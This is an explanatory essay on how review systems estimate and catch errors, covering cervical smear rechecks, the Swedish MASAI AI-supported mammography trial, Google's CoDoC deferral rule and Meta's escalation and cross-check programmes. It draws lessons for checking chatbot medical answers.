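This formula appears in CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report written after regulators had closed ten laboratories as a threat to public health. The report put the lowest achievable miss rate for manual reading at about 5 per cent and treated a rate above 20 per cent as a possible sign of problems.

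The recheck works well as a measurement but corrects few of the errors. Ten women get a corrected result and 90 get a false all-clear, and finding those 90 would mean reading the remaining 8,640 negatives. Smear patients at least have another chance when they return for their next test, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may not get one. The CDC calculated that a laboratory with a miss rate of 25 per cent would miss the same lesion three years running only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). That assumes each miss is independent, which is optimistic if some lesions are hard to see.

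Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 missed slides among the negatives, the sample would usually contain between 4 and 16 of them, which gives an estimated miss rate of 9 to 29 per cent. The regulation also requires the laboratory to compare each individual's results with its overall figures. If ten cytotechnologists shared the 10,000 slides equally, the recheck would find only about one error per person, so a cytotechnologist with none might just have been lucky.

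The share of correct results makes a laboratory look better than it is, just as the agreement rate does for AI raters. In 1993 a Rhode Island hospital reviewed almost 30,000 smears after inspectors found serious deficiencies in its laboratory, and found that 99.4 per cent of the results had been correct. But in a worked example from the CDC, a laboratory that read 99.5 per cent of 1,000 slides correctly still missed a fifth of the abnormal ones.

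### Adding higher-risk patients

The regulation requires the rechecked cases to include some from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. This is sensible for rescue, since their negative slides are more likely to be wrong. It also breaks the simple multiplication by ten. Suppose that 600 of the 9,600 negatives come from higher-risk patients, and that the laboratory rechecks all of those and a random 360 of the others:

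| | Higher-risk patients | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides read as negative | 600 | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Missed abnormal slides among them | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Slides rechecked | 600 | 360 | 960 |
| Missed slides found | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Weight of each slide found | 1 | 25 | |
| Estimated misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Multiplying 52 by ten gives 520 missed slides, more than the 500 abnormal slides in the whole batch. Weighting each miss found by the number of slides it represents corrects the estimate. The laboratory rechecked every higher-risk slide, so each miss found there counts once. It rechecked one in 25 of the others, so each miss found among them counts 25 times, and the total comes back to 100.

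For the same number of readings, this mixed sample catches missed slides for 52 patients instead of 10. Its estimate is only a little less precise, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 35 missed slides instead of 30. An AI laboratory could do the same by checking every answer about drug doses and one in 25 of the rest, though the best rates depend on the budget and on where the errors are. It would still need to check some answers at random. The CDC report warned that focused review helps to locate problems but that only random rechecking can measure a miss rate. A weighted sample meets that condition because it selects randomly within each group.

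The regulation requires only an annual count of the negatives that "any rescreen" reclassified as definite lesions, and it doesn't mention weights. A laboratory that rechecks more smears from higher-risk patients this year than last could therefore report more errors even if its readers are just as accurate.

### How well the recheck works in practice

The example assumed that the second reader catches everything. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, argue that this is badly wrong. They cite an earlier trial in which rechecking caught only 30 per cent of missed slides when even slightly atypical cells counted as abnormal, and none at higher thresholds. The zero probably rests on few slides, since serious missed lesions are rare.

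With a 30 per cent catch rate, the recheck in the example would find 3 of the 10 missed slides in its sample. The laboratory would estimate 30 misses in total and calculate a miss rate of 30 / 430, or 7 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Renshaw and colleagues describe roughly this pattern. Most US laboratories reported catching well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides, whereas the figure in large blinded studies was around 80 per cent. Dividing the 30 misses by 0.3 would correct the estimate, but a laboratory that rechecks only negatives cannot measure the recheck's catch rate.

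Gill (2012) made a similar complaint in a public comment to a federal advisory committee, citing a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 smears and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. Luck can't explain this, even if 200,000 was really the number of smears screened and only a tenth were rechecked. At the error rate in the CDC's example, about a fifth of the cytotechnologists, rather than half, would then have had a clean record by chance.

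One alternative is to give every slide a quick second look. By 1999 all laboratories in Wales were doing this with their negatives, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. The recommended look lasted 60 seconds, and earlier research had found it as good at preventing misses as a full recheck of 10 per cent. Pantanowitz and colleagues cite several studies that found it better, but they warn that it may be impractical for a laboratory with many slides or few staff. In the example, spending one minute on each of the 9,600 negatives would take 160 hours, against at least 77 for a full reading of 960. But if the quick look caught only 30 of the 100 missed slides, it would take about five hours for each one caught, while the full recheck would take nearly eight even if it caught every missed slide in its sample.

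At least two Welsh laboratories also mixed known abnormal slides in with the others to test whether the quick look caught them. An AI laboratory could test its experts the same way, by giving them answers with a known fault.

Renshaw and colleagues used another method, rapid prescreening, on 51,792 routine smears in Montreal. One person looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds, and a different person then read it in full without knowing the first result. A pathologist settled the cases that either had flagged. Because the prescreener also saw the slides that the full reader would flag, the laboratory could measure what share of them the quick look caught. Suppose the full reader finds 400 abnormal slides and the prescreener had flagged 240 of them, or 60 per cent. If the prescreener also caught 60 that the full reader missed, the full reader missed an estimated 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The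 estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same difficult slides, which seems likely.

By this measure the Montreal laboratory caught 85 per cent of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88 per cent in the next eight, while individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. Renshaw and colleagues also asked whether a supervisor could identify weak readers with less work, from how often each one reported an abnormality. In the first period, readers who flagged more slides tended to catch more of the abnormal ones (a correlation of 0.83), but in the second the correlation fell to 0.28. Flag rates may help identify poor readers where mistakes are common, but they are little help in a group that already does well.

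Rereading a slide can't reveal a lesion whose cells never reached it. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes work at a Manchester hospital that retested a sample of women three months after a negative result, which can reveal these lesions as well as misread slides. Similarly, a physician who rereads a chatbot's answer may miss a problem if the user left out an important symptom.

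### Learning from slides that were missed years ago

The five-year look-back uses a diagnosis that didn't exist when the first reader saw the slide. Once a patient has a confirmed serious lesion, her old negative slides are much more likely than average to contain an abnormality. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* re-examined 61 negative smears from 41 women who later developed cervical cancer. Of the 59 that were good enough to judge, 16 (27 per cent) now looked abnormal, while all 122 smears from women without cervical disease were again negative. The share that looked abnormal was 52 per cent for cancers that began in glandular cells and 16 per cent for those that began in squamous cells, the flat cells on the cervix's surface. This difference can help a laboratory decide what to retrain its readers on.

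Hindsight can exaggerate such findings, because a reader who knows that a woman developed cancer will search her slide harder. In a Polish audit, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, 2023) guarded against this by mixing two other slides with each suspect one. Three pathologists judged all the slides independently, and at least two had to agree.

The look-back can't measure the overall miss rate, since it covers only women whose lesions were eventually found. It also covers only slides that the laboratory still holds, so it would not have led the fourth laboratory to the slides Embree had sent elsewhere. One commenter in the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards* (2016) wanted to narrow the requirement, arguing that the review did nothing to protect patients and taught staff little now that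 screening intervals were lengthening from one year to three or five. The department replied that federal law required it. The commenter's point about protection is fair, although the laboratory must tell the physician if an old error affects current care. The point about learning is less convincing, given how many errors were found when slides were re-examined.

A user's complaint, a corrected diagnosis or a newly discovered type of fault might later show an AI laboratory that raters had passed a faulty answer. The laboratory could then search for similar answers that raters had passed, if it had kept them.

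### Limits on a day's work

A cytotechnologist may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories, and must spend at least eight hours on them, or just under five minutes a slide. Part-time readers get a proportionally lower limit. The technical supervisor also sets a personal maximum for each reader, based partly on errors found in the 10 per cent review, and reassesses it at least every six months. Under the regulation, the 100-slide limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Zhong Sheng's employer, by contrast, kept raising the daily target for labelling patient records.

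The CDC report gives fatigue and haste as the reasons for the limits, but the exact number seems to be a matter of judgement. New York allows only 80 gynaecological slides a day. The revisions proposed by the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, keep that figure and also apply it to pathologists who are the first to examine a slide. In New York's 2016 standards, slides reviewed for the 10 per cent recheck also count towards the reviewer's limit. An AI laboratory needs the same rule for its experts, because audit readings are as tiring as any others. Otherwise it may measure its generalist raters against exhausted physicians and train its routing rule on those physicians' mistakes.

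Federal rules issued in 1992 also introduced an annual test of ten slides with known answers. According to CMS, each correct answer earns 10 points and the pass mark is 90. Anyone who calls a high-grade lesion or cancer negative loses 5 points, so they score at most 85 and fail. Few tests of AI raters weight errors so directly by the harm they could cause.

The test allows two hours, or five slides an hour, while the daily limit permits 12.5 an hour. Two consumer groups sued in 1993, arguing that the law required testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. A court agreed, but an appeals court partly reversed the decision, and in 2000 the government withdrew its proposal for a faster test. Almost all of the roughly 760 people and organisations that commented on the proposal had opposed it, pointing out that the daily limit was a maximum and that the test contained far more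 abnormal slides than ordinary work. Those are good reasons not to copy the maximum pace, but a reader who passes at five slides an hour may still miss more at twelve. An AI laboratory has the same problem if it lets raters take a qualifying test at their own speed and then gives them five minutes per answer.

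## Breast screening in Sweden: software decides who gets a second radiologist

Cervical smear laboratories give most normal slides one reader, but most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), even though they find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a routing rule that needs fewer readings. Most women's mammograms went to one radiologist, and only those that software scored as most suspicious went to a second.

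### Two readers, then a discussion

If either of the two radiologists reading a Swedish mammogram flags it, two radiologists discuss it and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests, as Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand explain in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024). The second reader therefore helps to find cancers, and the discussion reduces false alarms.

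Radiologists can also dismiss correct warnings during the discussion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists had flagged 258, and 20 of those were dropped in discussion, 11 from healthy women and 9 from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, cancers would make up a much smaller share of the dropped cases.

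Something similar happened when researchers replaced the second reader with software. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 disputed cases from 50,000 women at two British centres. They rejected false alarms from the software, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later. Escalating a case only helps if the expert recognises the fault once it has been flagged.

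### The MASAI rule and its results

The trial's software, Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The plan also called for automatically recalling women in the top 1 per cent of risk, except for obvious false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*.

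*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 per cent of the images went to a single reader. This explains the saving. For 1,000 women, double reading takes 2,000 readings, while the rule takes 900 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 1,100, or 45 per cent fewer. The trial measured a 44 per cent reduction, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

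Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and they analysed all but 19. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

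| | Software-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates, which show a 29 per cent increase, come from Sánchez.

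MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which had to show that the new method's interval cancer rate was at most 20 per cent higher than that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed, but the upper limit was close to the 1.20 margin. The data also fit an increase of up to 18 per cent, although AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the reduction as established. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031).

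### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed may later find a lump and get a diagnosis, whether one radiologist read her image or two. The count of these interval cancers therefore includes errors among images that nobody flagged, and avoids much of the verification bias that affects smear laboratories. Few AI evaluations have a comparable measure. An AI laboratory that passes a chatbot's medical answer rarely learns what happened to the patient, and can usually check the answer only against another rater's opinion.

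The measure is still imperfect, because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing suspicious in the other 82. Random assignment should spread such undetectable cancers evenly between MASAI's two groups, so the comparison stays fair. But these cancers make it harder to see any difference in how many visible cancers were missed.

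The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other group. If the Swiss proportions held in Sweden, radiologists could have spotted only about 29 of the 93. A drop of 11 would then be large compared with the 29 that better reading could have caught, but it is still small enough to be due to chance.

The same arithmetic shows where the higher sensitivity came from. Screening found roughly 340 cancers in the software group and 260 in the other:

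sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

That gives 340 / 422 ≈ 81 per cent against 260 / 353 ≈ 74 per cent. The software group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without the software, many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening or later, when they could have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to follow the women into the next round.

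### Routing and assistance in one package

MASAI can't show how much of this was due to the routing rule. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so a single reader in the software group had help that neither reader in the other group had. Separating the two effects would take at least one more group, such as one in which two radiologists read every woman's images with the software's marks.

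Other studies suggest that the software's marks may explain much of MASAI's gain in detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, pooled studies that used software to sort images, including MASAI. Cancer detection was about the same as with ordinary reading (a ratio of 1.02), and recalls fell by 11 per cent. In two American studies where one radiologist read with the software's marks on screen, detection rose by 31 per cent, close to MASAI's 29. This support is weak because the American estimate is compatible with anything from a 10 per cent fall to a 91 per cent rise. Researchers in the sorting studies had also chosen thresholds to keep detection at its old level, so those studies were unlikely to show a gain.

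This rule also limits what a second reader can add. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to past mammograms. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45 per cent of the interval cancers. Only one radiologist would therefore have read the mammograms for more than half of the cancers that two radiologists had not found.

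At least one radiologist still read every MASAI image. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with software on low-risk cases, which is a much smaller step than letting a model judge approve medical answers that no physician sees. In a Spanish study, the software cleared low-risk mammograms alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent among 31,301 women. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. Only later diagnoses, or an audit of a sample of the cleared images, could show how many cancers the software missed.

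Hall summarises further limitations that Gommers and colleagues list. The trial used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, covered a single screening round, and collected no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, added in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. Their experience matters because the rule leaves most women with a single reader.

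### CoDoC: the software's answer or the clinician's

Google researchers had earlier proposed a different rule, CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which chooses whether to accept the software's answer or the clinician's. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs for each past case the software's confidence score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the confirmed diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It never uses the image itself.

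CoDoC is a trained deferral rule that compares how often the software and the clinicians were right at each score. Suppose the software was right on 99 per cent of past mammograms scoring near 0.05, and radiologists on 97 per cent. CoDoC would accept the software's answer for a new image with that score. If the software was right on 70 per cent of those scoring near 0.45, and radiologists on 85 per cent, CoDoC would send a new image with that score to a radiologist. The full calculation weighs missed cancers and false alarms separately, and the hospital chooses how much each counts.

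Cut-offs are hard to choose because cancers are rare and there are few at any given score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, had 243 cancers among the 12,169 cases they used to fit the British version. With so few, many cut-offs can fit the past data equally well but perform differently on new patients. The team therefore smoothed the data across neighbouring scores before looking for the points where the clinicians became more accurate than the software.

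CoDoC and MASAI use their experts in almost opposite ways:

| Software's score | MASAI | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One radiologist | Software clears the woman |
| Middle | One radiologist | Radiologists decide |
| High | Two radiologists | Software recalls the woman |

MASAI adds expert time where cancer is most likely. CoDoC uses experts where the software is less reliable than they are, which is closer to routing by expert gain. CoDoC could save more expert time, but it would also do more harm if the software were confidently wrong, because no radiologist would look at those images.

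Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. They compared it with British double reading, in which the second reader can see the first one's opinion and a third may arbitrate. They report 25 per cent fewer false positives with no loss of sensitivity, and 66 per cent less work for clinicians. However, their results table shows specificity rising from 96.1 to 96.9 per cent, which implies a drop in false positives of about a fifth. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC did better than both the software and the clinicians when paired with three of five commercial products. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

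All of this was simulated. Dvijotham and Cemgil called the work "purely theoretical", and no trial of CoDoC on live patients appears to have followed. Google has since tested its mammography software in a simpler role. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 British mammograms the software found 54 per cent of cancers, against 44 per cent for the first reader, with slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, and the data had shifted enough that they reset its threshold. A similar shift would be a problem for CoDoC, because its rule consists entirely of cut-offs on the score.

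### How a high-risk queue changes the reader

CoDoC's simulation also assumes that radiologists would judge an image the same way if software had selected it for them, but reader studies give good reason to doubt this.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 American radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1 per cent of the cases the radiologists saw, and they missed 30 per cent of the inserted ones. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so the mix of cases may not fully explain why they missed fewer cancers. But Evans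 and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a much larger rise in false alarms. Their radiologists read the 758 old mammograms without knowing that half showed women with cancer:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half-cancer queue, no software | 81% | 67% |
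| Half-cancer queue, with software | 75% | 86% |

In ordinary screening, a specificity of 67 per cent would mean recalling about 330 healthy women in every 1,000 instead of 20. Part of the change may have other causes, since the study used different radiologists and withheld the earlier mammograms that help a reader to dismiss a harmless feature. The software was set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and it moved the readers' balance between missed cancers and false alarms back towards its own. With its help they caught 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously caught.

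Experts can also become less careful when software finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen in which ten readers judged 60 cases with and without software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it, and eye tracking showed slightly less visual attention to the images. The sample was small and included far more software errors than a clinic would see, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result is still worrying for a rule that gives low-scoring images to one reader, because no colleague is there to catch the mistake.

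Experts don't automatically act on the software's referrals, though. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, software sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Each cancer found took about 122 extra readings, most of them no longer than a routine one. Later diagnoses would show whether the readers were right to dismiss the other 1,290 cases.

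Telling experts where an opinion came from may also help. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed second readers a first reader's marks and told them only half the time whether a person or software had made them. The second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19 per cent of cases when they knew the source, and in 14 per cent when they didn't. One of the researchers works for the software's maker.

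In MASAI, about one woman in 18 in the high-risk queue had a cancer found at screening, against one in 1,100 in the other queue, assuming that a score of 10 covered 87 per cent of these cancers, as in the retrospective study. Radiologists may have become more suspicious when reading the first queue and less suspicious when reading the second, and these changes could offset each other in the overall specificity of 98.5 per cent. An AI laboratory that sends physicians only suspicious answers risks the same effect. To reduce that risk, it could mix the audit sample into the same queue and withhold the model judge's score until the physician has recorded a verdict.

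Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the double-reading group's images. The team can then compare radiologists who saw the scores with radiologists who didn't, separately for low-risk and high-risk women.

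## Meta's moderation: frontline reviewers, escalation teams and the Oversight Board

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, frontline reviewers decide whether a post breaks the wording of a rule. Only specialised teams may also consider what the poster meant, so when a post's meaning depends on context, the result depends on whether anyone passes it to those teams. In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, the second radiologist has the same training as the first and answers the same question.

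### From software to the Oversight Board

Software first scans posts for likely violations and compares images with ones reviewers have already judged. It can remove a post without human review. Users can report posts it missed.

Frontline reviewers come next, applying the public Community Standards and a more detailed set of internal guidelines. Some work for outside companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Frontline reviewers are Meta's nearest equivalent to generalist raters, although many are familiar with the language and country a post comes from.

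A reviewer who is unsure can escalate a post to a specialised team inside Meta. These teams can enforce rules that need extra context, such as parts of the ban on veiled threats. They can also leave up a rule-breaking post if it is newsworthy, or depart from a rule's wording when following it would conflict with the rule's stated purpose.

The last level is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions from outside. Five members decide each case with help from outside researchers and translators, and a majority of the whole Board must approve their decision. Meta has to carry out the Board's ruling on the post but only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

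Very few posts are escalated beyond frontline review. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* cites Meta's figure of about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, even 99 per cent accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. Cross-check, a programme of extra reviews, sent about 0.01 per cent of the content marked for enforcement to people who could weigh context. That is 10,000 a day if both figures count the same items. Even if all 10,000 were mistakes, these reviewers would see only 1 per cent of the million.

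### Why frontline reviewers don't judge intent

Meta tells frontline reviewers to apply the letter of a rule and not to evaluate intent, which it says avoids subjectivity and keeps decisions consistent. If 20 reviewers each guessed at a poster's motive, they might reach different decisions about the same joke, and their own politics could influence them. A supervisor can also check whether a reviewer applied the wording correctly, but can't easily check a guess about motive. In its response to the cross-check opinion, Meta said it had kept context-specific decisions away from larger groups of reviewers because "quality and consistency of review suffers".

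Moderation errors can occur when a post's wording and meaning differ. Meta may remove a post that repeats a racist insult to condemn it, and it lists such removals among its known mistakes. It may also leave up a post that expresses the same racist hatred in coded language.

### The Knin cartoon

In December 2021 a Facebook page that described itself as a Croatian news portal posted a two-minute edit of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, the edit replaced Hamelin with Knin, a Croatian city that was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Rats take over the city, and a piper from Čavoglave, a village associated with an anti-Serb song, leads them into a tractor, which vanishes. When Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, some Serbs fled on tractors. The narrator concludes that the rats "disappeared forever from these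 lands", though nobody in the video mentions Serbs by name.

Facebook's hate speech rule banned comparing an ethnic group to animals that people see as inferior, and the internal guidelines specifically listed vermin. The video drew more than 380,000 views and 397 reports, 362 of them for hate speech. Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times that it broke no rule, and none escalated it. After a number of these decisions, software began closing new reports automatically so that people would not keep reviewing the same post. A user whose report was closed this way appealed to the Board. Another reviewer then looked at the video and also found no violation.

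Meta stood by this result when the Board shortlisted the case. Its Content Policy team reviewed the video again only in late January 2022, after the Board had chosen the case for full review. The team removed the video because it decided that the video complied with the letter of the hate speech rule but violated its spirit. While drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta changed its position again and concluded that the video had violated the letter of the rule too.

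The reviewers probably understood the reference, since they spoke the language and comments under the video show that ordinary viewers understood it. The Oversight Board concluded that reviewers had consistently read the rule as covering only explicit comparisons. What Meta's own specialists did supports this explanation. They first read the rule the same way, and they removed the video because they were allowed to look beyond its wording.

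All 40 reviewers passed the video, an agreement rate of 100 per cent, but they were following the same limited instruction, so a forty-first would probably have passed it too. Forty opinions would have been valuable if the reviewers had erred independently. If each had only a one in five chance of catching the violation, the chance of all 40 missing it would have been 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500.

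A rule that escalates posts when reviewers disagree would also have missed the video, because the useful disagreement was between the reviewers and the users who kept reporting it. People can organise to report a post simply because they dislike it, so Meta has good reason not to remove posts based on report counts alone. But those counts could still trigger escalation, since a wrongly escalated post takes only some of a specialist's time.

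Meta encouraged reviewers to escalate "trending" content and anything they had doubts about. But it gave them no clear threshold for "trending", and the Board suspected that automatically closing reports had made the video's spread harder to notice. Reviewers who read the rule narrowly also had no reason for doubt. The Board called the failure to escalate "a systemic breakdown".

It recommended telling reviewers that the rule covers implicit references when people would reasonably understand them. Rewriting an instruction improves every later decision it applies to, so it can be a better use of specialists' time than correcting decisions one by one. But the new wording brings back some of the judgement Meta wanted to avoid, since reviewers may differ over what people would reasonably understand.

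### An error copied by an image bank

The Knin reports changed nothing because reviewers kept rejecting them. In a Colombian case, reviewers accepted nearly every appeal, and the mistake still continued.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Colombia's national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the cartoon had wrongly been added to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that reviewers have already judged. Software converts each banked image into a string of data, called a hash, and searches for posts that match. Meta had set this bank, which covered criminal organisations, to remove any matching post.

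Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210, or 98 per cent. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the image stayed in the bank. The removals and successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had removed the image from the bank. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost, because Meta upheld that removal under a different rule. If that appeal had succeeded, the Board might never have learned of the problem.

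The Oversight Board treats this as an example of how software can multiply one reviewer's error. But Meta said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank, so if the safeguard worked as described, two people made the same mistake.

A faulty entry in a bank deserves far more expert attention than a faulty decision on one post. If an image would cause 1,000 wrongful removals, for example, an expert review that takes it out of the bank achieves 1,000 times as much as one that restores a single post. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the actual number.

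Appeals can help find wrongly banked images with little extra work. Suppose users normally win 20 per cent of their appeals. If the decisions are independent, the chance of winning the first five appeals against a correctly banked image is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Five straight wins would therefore have justified a specialist's check, long before the total reached 215. The audit sample would still be needed, because many people never appeal, and an appeal against a removal can't reveal a harmful post that stayed up.

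Meta accepted much of this argument. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that more of its banks would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses a group of matched images after a few successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that reviewers can check the images again. Meta said that staff already identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for some established banks.

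Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, partly because a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier error. The Colombian appeals were one such later stage, and they corrected 210 posts but not the bank.

### Cross-check: extra review for prominent users

Cross-check is meant to prevent wrongful removals. When software or a reviewer marks certain posts as violations, Meta leaves them up while more people review them. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal described the programme, drawing on documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Board to review it.

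The Oversight Board found two routes into the extra review. One was for users on lists that Meta kept, including politicians, celebrities, news organisations and business partners. The other was for any post selected by an algorithm called the cross-check ranker. The selection was based on how sensitive the topic was, how severe the penalty would be, how many people the post might reach, how likely the first decision was to be wrong, and who had posted it.

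| | Listed users | Posts chosen by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time left |
| Review by a team that can weigh context | Always, before any removal | Rarely |
| If nobody gets to the post | It stays up until someone does | The original penalty applies after two to four days |
| First decisions that reviewers reversed | 30 to 90 per cent, depending on the period | About 80 per cent, later about 70 |

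A listed user's post went first to a regional team with local knowledge. If that team found a violation, the post went to an Early Response Team, which could weigh context and make exceptions but relied on the regional team for translation and background. A post could go through five reviews, the last by global leadership, before Meta removed it. The process took more than five days on average, and 222 days for one post.

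The ranker was good at finding probable mistakes, since reviewers reversed most of the decisions it selected. But listed users' posts came first in the queue, even in periods when reviewers upheld most of the decisions against those users. Posts the ranker had chosen expired before anyone reviewed them, and Meta went ahead with penalties that were probably wrong in most cases. Researchers have also modeled congested review queues like this one mathematically.

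The Board objected that business value had largely decided who got the experts' attention. Meta chose which businesses to list partly by how much they spent or earned on its apps. The highest sensitivity tag meant that a mistaken removal risked reaching Meta's chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta had a team to ensure it listed all eligible government officials, but no comprehensive way to decide which journalists and human rights defenders to include. The United States and Canada had 9 per cent of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42 per cent of the content reviewed through the lists. Average revenue per person there was about 12 times that in Asia-Pacific.

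Popular accounts may deserve extra care because wrongly removing their posts deprives more readers, but their popularity also increases the harm from posts that should come down. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also told the Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

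The review process favoured leaving posts up, because it ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation. Suppose a post breaks a rule and each of four extra reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Meta would have counted that error as a success, because it judged cross-check by the share of decisions that reviewers reversed and wanted that share to be high. The Board saw no sign that Meta tracked whether the final decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

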